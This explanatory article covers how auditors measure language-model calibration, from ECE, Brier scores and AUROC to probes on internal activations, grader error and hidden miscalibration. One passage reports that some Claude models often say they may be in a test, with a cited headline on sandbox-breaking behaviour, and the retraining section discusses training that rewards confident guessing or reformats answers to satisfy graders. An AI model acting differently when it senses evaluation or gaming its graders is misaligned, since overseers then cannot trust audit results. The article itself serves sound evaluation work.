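# Can a language model's internal signals serve as evidence in a calibration audit?

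## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and what would an audit have to show?

A language model is calibrated when the confidence attached to its answers matches how often those answers are right. In a large batch of answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, and researchers later applied it to machine-learning classifiers and then to large language models.

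Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that has confidence 0.7 in every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

People tend to act on answers that sound sure and double-check answers that sound hesitant, so misplaced confidence does harm beyond the error itself. Developers seldom publish figures on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration, so someone else has to measure it. A calibration audit is a measurement of calibration by someone who must vouch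 for the result, whether an outside evaluator, a regulator or a developer's own testing team. Most auditors work from what the model returns to a user. Some researchers propose also using the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Whether that evidence is useful depends on what the auditor is trying to establish.

### Answers, confidence and outcomes

An audit uses a list of a model's predictions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) represents each prediction as a triple (*a*, *p*, *y*), where *a* is the answer, *p* is the confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

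Auditors have to grade each answer as correct or incorrect. String comparison is enough for multiple-choice questions. For free text, auditors often use another language model to check whether answers such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same. Automatic graders make mistakes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares several confidence signals in five small Qwen2.5 models. People checked 200 of the study's automatic grades and agreed with 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that the grader had marked wrong because of their formatting.

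Confidence is harder to obtain, because no single part of a language model stores a number for it. Auditors can get it from four main sources.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is stated confidence, a number or phrase the model gives when prompted to rate how likely its answer is to be correct. Another measure is token probability. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, so researchers often take the *T*-th root of the product for an answer of *T* tokens.

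To measure sampling agreement, the auditor asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and counts how often the answers agree in meaning. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, and the auditor doesn't need to see its probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question, which took about ten times as much computation as drawing one.

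Finally, an auditor can let the model abstain. In the same study, the prompt offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so each decision to answer or pass is some evidence of the model's confidence, even though the model doesn't state a number.

These sources can give very different results. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. When the models were allowed to pass on the same questions, they did so 26.8% of the time. An auditor therefore has to name the source when reporting whether a model is calibrated.

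### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 of the answers, and 48 of those are right. It states 60% confidence for the other 40, and 20 of those are right. Overall, it answers 68 of the 100 correctly.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

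$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - q_k|$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of answers in bin *k*, $p_k$ is their mean confidence and $q_k$ is the share of them that are correct. In the example, the answers given with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given with 60% confidence are right 50% of the time. The model is overconfident by 0.10 in both bins, so ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

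$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Each right answer given at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. At 60% confidence, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors for the hundred answers add up to 20.6, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.206.

That figure mixes several things, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 pulls them apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Within one bin the expected squared error is

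$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The term $(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ is scatter that would remain even if the confidence were exactly right. Averaged over the bins, the scatter equals the scatter of the whole set minus the spread between the bins, so the score splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

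The first term is the average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$ over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share $w_k$ of the answers. The second is the same weighted average of $(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, where $\bar{y}$ is overall accuracy. The third, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, is the variance of correctness across all the answers.

Reliability is an error term despite its name, so a low value is good. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes ECE as the absolute-value counterpart of reliability. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and it is subtracted from the score because a signal that sorts answers into better and worse groups is useful. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

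For the hundred answers, reliability is 0.010, resolution is 0.0216 and uncertainty is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. The sum 0.010 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 equals the Brier score of 0.206. The match is exact because every answer in a bin has the same confidence. When confidence varies within a bin, the match is only approximate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports differences of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence on real data.

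Discrimination is a confidence signal's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 68 × 32 = 2,176 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 960 of them and lower confidence in 240, and the other 976 are ties. AUROC is therefore (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67.

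Now keep the hundred answers exactly as they are and change only the numbers that the model attaches to them.

| Confidence for the group of 60 / the group of 40 | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (original) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0216 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| 80% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| 68% / 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 90% | 0.28 | 0.088 | 0.0216 | 0.284 | 0.33 |

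Subtracting ten points from every stated confidence makes calibration perfect but doesn't change discrimination. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) states the general rule that recalibration after the fact can reduce only the reliability term, and that recovering lost information takes a different signal. Stating 68%, the overall accuracy, for every answer also brings ECE to zero, but the confidence then carries no information about which answers are wrong. Swapping the two labels reverses the ranking without changing resolution, because resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. An auditor therefore needs AUROC to check whether high confidence goes with right answers.

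Real models show the same separation between calibration and ranking. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, of which it got 75.5% right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.74. Token probability had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.76, so it ranked answers slightly better but matched actual accuracy less closely.

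Ghosh and colleagues found a wider split on 842 questions for which they had every signal. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence mostly stayed close to the average accuracy, like the row of 68s in the table, and ECE is defined in a way that gives such confidence a low score. ECE also has practical problems, such as its dependence on the choice of bins.

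### Training, activations and probes

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen replies that score well with human raters or on an automatic check of the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) note in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that human raters favour fluent, confident and agreeable replies, and that nothing in post-training directly supervises the model's internal states. Post-training can therefore change answer style (hedging, format, length, willingness to abstain, the confidence figures given) while leaving the model's knowledge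 much the same.

Those internal states are long lists of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer turns each token into a vector, typically of some thousands of numbers in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: 28 of them in the larger Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what a layer does. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, a second module (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector that came in:

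$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

The running total *h* is the residual stream, through which each layer passes its results to later layers. "Activations" are *h* and the other intermediate values. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Someone with access only to outputs can observe the model only from this step on. White-box access means access to the weights and all earlier activations.

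Activations come without labels, so a researcher who wants to know whether they carry information about errors has to go looking. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model. The model answers some thousands of questions, the researcher records *h* at one layer and one token position for each answer, and a grader marks the answers right or wrong. A linear probe then computes

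$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty of −log *p* for each right answer and −log(1 − *p*) for each wrong one. A high *p* on a wrong answer costs a great deal. Minimising the penalty pushes *p* towards the actual chance of being right, so the output of a probe can take the place of *p* in the triple, and ECE, the Brier score and AUROC apply to it as they do to stated confidence.

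The test has to use questions that were not used in training. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at all 36 layers of a forecasting model, held back a tenth of the training questions to choose among versions of each probe, and then tested the probes on 302 other questions with ten answers each.

A good score on new questions is not conclusive, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Researchers therefore train a second probe on random labels and call the difference in accuracy between the two probes selectivity. Linear probes are popular partly because they are less able to fit spurious patterns. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus in the field that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

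A sensible control for error prediction is a classifier that sees only the text of the question, since some questions are visibly harder than others. Ghosh and colleagues included such a control for probes that predicted a related target, whether sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 fact-recall settings, a classifier built on the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative, so much of that early signal may have come from the question's wording.

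A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers test whether the model uses it by removing the direction the probe picked out, or replacing its value with the value from another input, and checking whether the output changes.

### Three things an audit might set out to show

An auditor might want to show that the confidence users see is calibrated, that the model holds information about its errors that it does not report, or that a round of training improved what the model knows and not just how it expresses itself. These claims need different evidence, and a result that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

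An audit of the confidence users see has to compare that confidence with graded outcomes. In a chat window users see only the generated text, so the evidence must be the model's stated confidence, or the hedging that stands in for it, collected under the prompts and settings of real use. The model in the example fails this test at 90% and 60% and passes it at 80% and 50%. A probe result doesn't affect the outcome, because even if the activations identified every wrong answer perfectly, users would still read "90%" on answers that are right 80% of the time. The claim that stated confidence is calibrated is modest, since a model that is right 68% of the time satisfies it by stating 68% for every answer.

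To show that a model has information about its errors that it doesn't report, an audit must compare an internal signal with the model's outputs. Suppose a probe divides the 60 answers stated at 90% into a group of 50 with 45 right and a group of 10 with 3 right. Resolution over the hundred answers rises from 0.0216 to 0.0516. Relabelling the stated confidence levels could not have produced this increase, because all 60 answers had the same level. The probe therefore provides information about errors that stated confidence does not. But token probability or sampling agreement might pick out the same ten answers, in which case the auditor would not need the activations. The audit therefore has to measure the internal signal's added value, which is how much it improves the prediction of errors beyond everything obtainable from outputs.

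Studies differ on how much knowledge models hold but don't report. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of scoring candidate answers to factual questions. Internal scoring beat every output-based method in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average gap of 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered YES to every one, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the scores the model computed for YES and NO, just before it picked a word, gave an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the information missing from its answers had reached the output stage. An auditor with access to those scores could have read it there without a probe.

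The target of the prediction matters as much as the baseline. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that activations at the line break after an answer predicted whether the model would later judge its own answer to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best baseline without activations reached 0.908. This error-detection signal predicts the model's verdict, but the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers when it checked them, so a signal that tracks the verdict closely can still miss many errors.

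To show that training improved a model's knowledge, the auditor has to compare the model before and after training. Suppose ECE falls from 0.10 to zero. The new version might give the same answers but state 80% and 50% confidence instead of 90% and 60%. Or it might still state 90% and 60% but now get 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 right. ECE is zero in both cases, but the model got better at the questions only in the second. Accuracy distinguishes the cases here, because it stays at 68% in the first and rises to 78% in the second.

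Higher accuracy does not always mean that a model knows more. Villuri and colleagues raised the small model's accuracy from 50% to 81% by changing one number, the threshold between YES and NO, without changing the model's weights. If a round of post-training had produced the same shift, it would have looked like learning. To show a change in knowledge, an audit therefore has to hold answer style fixed or examine the model's internal signals, for example by fitting the same kind of probe to both versions of the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this for arithmetic at two stages of post-training and recovered the carried digits about equally well from both, though this does not establish that either version used those digits to reach its answer.

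## How do auditors measure calibration from outputs, and where does the measurement fail?

An output-based audit uses only what the model returns to a user or through an API. The auditor chooses questions, asks them under fixed conditions, records each answer with its confidence, grades the answers and compares confidence with accuracy. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the difficulty is in deciding how to carry out each step. Two auditors who decide differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

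### Choosing questions and fixing the conditions

If a bank wants to know whether customers can rely on the confidence its assistant states, the auditor should draw questions at random from the ones customers actually ask, because measured calibration can vary with the set of answers. A public benchmark is cheaper, but its mix of topics, difficulty and question format will differ from the bank's. Format alone can change the result. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters on 7,731 facts and found that calibration improved as they gave the models more answer options. A score from four-option questions is therefore a poor substitute for a score on customers' open-ended questions.

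Next the auditor holds constant everything that could alter the replies, including the exact model version, the bank's standing instructions to the model, the model's access to search or other tools, and the wording of the request for confidence. Whether the prompt attributes an answer to the model or to the user also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that assistant models are significantly more confident in the same answer when the conversation shows it as their own. The auditor should match these settings to the conditions customers will meet, and record them before seeing any outcomes to avoid later picking the prompt that gives the most convenient score.

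Vendors limit what an auditor can hold constant. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all available to customers only through an interface, without the weights. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, always reasons before it answers. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, which normally control how random the output is.

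When the vendor controls a model's sampling randomness, an auditor can still ask the model to state its confidence, repeat a question to measure how often the answers agree, or offer the option to pass, because these methods need only text. But agreement rates for two vendors' models may not be comparable, since the vendors may have chosen different levels of randomness. Token probability is available only where the interface returns it, and the auditor has to check that for the exact model under audit.

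A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, stated that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding concerns behaviour in general, not stated confidence, but it is still a good reason to make audit questions look like ordinary user questions.

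### Collecting the confidence

The choice of confidence source can outweigh every other choice. Kissling and colleagues turned each candidate answer to a factual question into a sentence, such as a statement that a certain person died in a certain country. They computed the probability the model gave each sentence, rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to one, and took the most probable sentence as the model's answer. They then computed confidence in several ways, including:

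- the rescaled probability of the winning answer
- its margin over the runner-up
- its average probability over five rephrasings, counting zero whenever a different answer won
- a score based on how widely the answers to the five rephrasings were spread

For the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error was 0.086 with the plain probability, 0.040 with the margin, 0.048 with the average and 0.433 with the spread. The model and the facts were the same each time, so someone could make the model look well or badly calibrated by choosing a different measure of confidence. Averaging over rephrasings gave the best Brier score for every model in the comparison, but it takes five times as many queries as a single phrasing.

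### Grading, binning and sampling error

Accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of answers. If the true accuracy is *q* and the bin holds *n* independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For 100 answers at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error to 2 points takes 400 answers. In the example of the hundred answers, the model stated 60% confidence for 40 of them and got 20 of those right. The standard error for those 40 is about 8 points, so the ten-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy could easily be chance.

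Sampling error makes ECE noisy and also pushes it up, because ECE adds absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In a bin of 100 answers at 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 3 points. An auditor who measures an ECE of 0.03 with bins of that size may therefore be seeing only sampling error. One remedy is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. The auditor keeps the recorded confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its confidence as the probability of being right, and computes ECE, repeating this many times. The auditor can then check whether the real ECE is unusually high compared with the simulated ones.

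The number of bins also affects the result. Using many bins leaves few answers in each, which makes the measurement noisier. If there are only a few, answers of quite different confidence share a bin, and overconfidence at one end can offset underconfidence at the other. Ghosh and colleagues report that a probe's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used ten bins instead of fifteen on the same predictions. Kissling and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each of 20 bins instead of fixing the bin widths. That helps when confidence is unevenly spread, but it can't separate hundreds of answers that all have the same stated confidence.

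Auditors commonly use the bootstrap to put an interval around ECE or any other score. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the score, repeating the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which questions were included. Auditors should redraw questions rather than individual answers, because ten answers to one question provide much less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

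A larger sample doesn't remove grading errors. Suppose the grader marks a share *a* of right answers as wrong and a share *b* of wrong answers as right. Measured accuracy is then

$$m = q(1-a) + (1-q)b$$

If true accuracy is 80% and the grader rejects 10% of right answers but accepts no wrong ones (*a* = 0.10, *b* = 0), measured accuracy is 72%. A model that states 80% confidence on these questions is calibrated but looks overconfident by 8 points. If the grader instead rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones (*a* = *b* = 0.05), a true accuracy of 95% measures as 90.5% and a true accuracy of 20% measures as 23%. A calibrated model then seems overconfident on questions it usually gets right and underconfident on questions it usually gets wrong.

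An auditor can have people check a sample of the grades, use the results to estimate *a* and *b*, and then solve the equation for *q*. The sample has to cover each type of question, because the overall error rate can be low even when one grader is often wrong. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, all five grades that people disputed came from the symbolic mathematics grader, one of four automatic graders. It was right on only 90% of its grades that people checked.

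### What developers and benchmarks publish

Developers publish few calibration figures that an auditor could start from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine model families, though they describe their review as illustrative rather than complete. They mention one earlier exception, the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback had affected the model's calibration.

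Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's safety and abilities, give little sign of a change. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a chapter on hallucinations, whose only subsection covers performance in cases that users had flagged. No heading in the card's first nine chapters mentions calibration. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same heading on user-flagged cases.

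Performance on cases that users flag can't replace a calibration figure, because those cases aren't a random sample of use and an error rate alone doesn't account for the model's confidence.

The opening of the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, harmlessness and the model's safety as an agent, but gives no calibration figure for any of them. Headings and opening summaries are weak evidence that a calibration result is missing, since a developer could report it under another heading. Even so, anyone comparing calibration across developers would have to search for a figure.

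Two published figures might not be comparable. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that laboratories often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Calibration figures could also differ in the source of the confidence.

Benchmark makers could fill part of the gap with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that new benchmarks usually come with a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone, although a calibration score needs only a confidence and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that major leaderboards add a column for it. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing, because many different answers can be acceptable and neither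 "correct" nor "confidence in the answer" has a settled definition. Kissling and colleagues publish calibration scores alongside accuracy, but only for small open models and factual statements with a fixed list of possible answers.

### Three ways of asking for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues audited five models from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using a design they fixed in advance. Four were assistants with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was the base version of the largest. Each model answered 500 questions in each of six tiers, for a total of 15,000 answers. Three tiers tested recall. Two of these used questions from the PopQA dataset, one about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones, and the third used short factual questions from SimpleQA, which its makers wrote to be difficult for models. The other three tiers tested reasoning, one with grade-school arithmetic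 from GSM8K and two with easier and harder problems from the mathematics dataset MATH.

The researchers recorded their hypotheses and pass rules in a version-controlled protocol in advance. They asked for stated confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and through the choice to answer or pass. If all three measure the same thing, they should put the answers in roughly the same order. One rule therefore required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of measures, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

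| Ways of asking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

No pair came close, partly because most of the numbers were 90 or higher, and a measure that gives nearly every answer the same score can't rank them. The answer-or-pass choice has only two values, which also lowers the correlation. These models may therefore still have some stable sense of their own reliability. But the table does show that a calibration figure from one prompt is a poor guide to the figure another prompt would give, so an auditor should publish the exact wording and try several variants.

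An auditor has to turn confidence labels into numbers before computing ECE. In one version of the analysis, each label's number was the share of answers with that label that were correct. This makes the labels look calibrated automatically, because the confidence is copied from the outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues recognised the circularity and gave each label a fixed probability instead. Anyone auditing everyday hedges such as "probably" faces the same choice.

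The measurement failed differently for the base model, which used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". The researchers therefore excluded its stated confidence, so they could not compare the base model with the assistant trained from it, as they had planned.

The researchers also hypothesized that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but this hypothesis failed. On the pooled test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement, and the difference between the best and worst signals was too small to distinguish from zero. Because each signal was measured on different questions, the researchers also compared the signals on the 842 questions that had all of them.

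On those matched questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE but half the resolution of sampling agreement. In the Brier score decomposition, sampling agreement was about 0.006 worse on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution, so the difference in resolution mattered more. An auditor who reported only ECE would have recommended stated confidence, even though it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

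The low ECE describes stated confidence after an expert has corrected it. The stated values came from the labels, and the researchers recalibrated them before scoring. The models got only 28% of the matched questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and tier the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%. Users of these models would not have seen such low confidence values. The raw ratings were mostly 90 or more and would probably have had a much higher ECE.

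Recalibrating each combination of model and question set separately also adds information, because the correction depends on how hard that set was for that model. The pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the sets. Those differences may also account for some of the resolution of stated confidence.

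The study's five models all belong to one family, the largest has 7 billion parameters, and the matched comparison covers a third of the 30 combinations. The ranking of signals could be different for a large commercial model. The measurement failures depend less on model size, and an auditor should check for them in any model.

### Errors that cancel

Pooling different kinds of question can also hide miscalibration completely. Suppose the bank's assistant states 70% confidence in each of 200 answers, 100 about fees and 100 about interest calculations. It gets 90 of the fee answers and 50 of the interest answers right. Overall, 140 of the 200 answers are right, or 70%, so ECE is zero. But the assistant is underconfident by 20 points about fees and overconfident by 20 points about interest, so its stated confidence badly misleads a customer who asks about interest.

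An auditor who thinks of separating fees from interest will see the problem at once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, consider what to do when nobody knows the relevant groups in advance. They start from the residual of each answer, which is the outcome minus the confidence. At 70% confidence a right answer has a residual of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. A single residual is mostly noise, but the average over many similar questions estimates the local gap between accuracy and confidence:

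$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

Here *x* is the question of interest, the $x_i$ are questions with known outcomes, and the weight *K* shrinks as the distance between two questions grows. A negative value means overconfidence near *x*, and a positive value means underconfidence.

The estimate depends on which questions count as near each other. If a neighbourhood mixes fees with interest, the residuals cancel as they did in the pooled score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small neural network to arrange the questions so that the local averages are as far from zero as possible, by maximising the mean of $\hat\delta(x)^2$. On its own, this objective would isolate every question, leaving its own noisy residual as the local "average". They prevent this by penalising neighbourhoods that contain too little weight. They then estimate the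 gap for each test question from its neighbours in the training set, without using the test questions' outcomes to group them.

The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters of points, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled results looked nearly calibrated. The method received no cluster labels, but its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true calibration gaps.

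For real models, they tested twelve base models from four families on four datasets: three multiple-choice tests and one set of human preferences between pairs of replies. For each of the 48 combinations, they selected the test questions with an estimated gap of more than 5 points and compared the calibration error of the worse group, overconfident or underconfident, with that of the whole test set. In 18 combinations, the worse group's error was at least 0.06 higher, and that group contained an average of 41% of the test questions. Existing categories may not be enough to find these errors. The preference data is divided into "helpful" and "harmless" examples, but for Qwen3-8B the method found opposite errors that this division did not capture.

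These results don't show how common the problem is in commercial assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models because their confidence varies more widely than that of assistants, and they measured it from the models' probabilities, not from the confidence the models stated. An assistant that claims at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer might be overconfident almost everywhere, with little underconfidence to cancel it. The gap was also below 0.06 in the other 30 combinations.

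Standard recalibration doesn't fix miscalibration within particular groups of questions, because it makes the same adjustment to every answer with a given confidence value. No single replacement for 70% can be right for both the fee questions and the interest questions. In the experiments, these methods improved the overall score but often worsened calibration on questions where the model had been well calibrated. Adjusting each answer's confidence by its local gap reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident groups.

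Measuring calibration within groups requires more answers. If an auditor splits 1,000 answers into ten topics with ten bins each, every bin holds about ten answers, and at 80% accuracy the standard error of a bin's measured accuracy is 13 percentage points. An auditor who searches many groups will also find some that look miscalibrated by chance. A practical approach is to choose a few groups that matter to users in advance and collect enough answers for each. If the auditor finds another suspect group while searching, they can test it on new questions.

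### What the outputs can establish

With this care, an auditor can measure the calibration of the confidence that users see. Suppose the bank's assistant states 90% confidence in 700 answers to a random sample of customers' questions, and 560 of them are right. Accuracy is 80%, give or take 3 points. If people have checked the grading, the auditor can report that the assistant is overconfident when it states 90% confidence, whatever a probe shows.

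Auditors can also use outputs to look for a better signal than stated confidence. If sampling agreement separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, as it did in the Qwen models, the bank could use it to decide which answers a person should check.

The finding applies to one model version under one set of instructions, and it doesn't explain the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence depends both on whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. If the vendor retrains the model and the overconfidence disappears, the auditor can confirm that the confidence figures customers see are better calibrated, but needs further evidence to say which of the two has changed.

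## How can training change a calibration score without changing what the model knows?

When a model's ECE improves after a vendor retrains it, the cause may be a change in what the model knows, how it presents its answers, or how the grader marks them. In the triple (*a*, *p*, *y*), answer style affects the confidence *p*, the form of the answer *a*, and whether the model answers at all. The grader turns *a* into the outcome *y*, and the mark can depend on the answer's form as well as its content, so training can change *y* by changing only the form.

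Developers can change a model's answer style without intending to affect its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the observation that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it, so training for such benchmarks rewards confident guessing.

### The hundred answers after retraining

In the earlier example, the model stated 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 48 were right, and 60% confidence in another 40, of which 20 were right. Each later row of this table describes a retrained version of the model with the same knowledge.

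| What training changes | Questions answered | Graded right | Accuracy on answered | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 100 | 68 | 68% | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| States 68% every time | 100 | 68 | 68% | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| States 80% for 90%, and 50% for 60% | 100 | 68 | 68% | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| Passes on the 40 doubtful questions | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 |
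| Writes answers in the form the grader expects | 100 | 78 | 78% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

The version that declines to answer 40 questions has an accuracy of 80% on the questions it answers, up from 68% when it answered them all, but it gives 20 fewer right answers. Its Brier score improves because the average now covers only the 60 easier questions. ECE stays at 0.10 because the model still states 90% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, and AUROC falls to 0.5 because all the remaining answers have the same confidence.

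The last row assumes a strict grader that originally marked ten right answers wrong because it couldn't parse their format. Six of these were in the group of 60 and four were in the group of 40. After training, the grader marks 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 as right. These figures match the earlier ones for a model that had really improved, so an auditor can't distinguish the two cases by accuracy.

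### Different numbers and different words

Training can change the confidence figure itself most easily. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a case close to the relabelling in the table. It compares ways of getting confidence from models, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on every question. ECE fell because average confidence moved closer to accuracy, but the confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

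Real methods can also give confidence that stays near average accuracy, like the 68% in the table. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tests stated confidence on medical questions about images. In its tests, SteerConf, which combines several sampled replies, had a low ECE on one benchmark because its estimates clustered near the average accuracy. SteerConf's AUROC was 0.693 with one model and 0.705 with another, compared with 0.926 and 0.884 for the paper's own training method.

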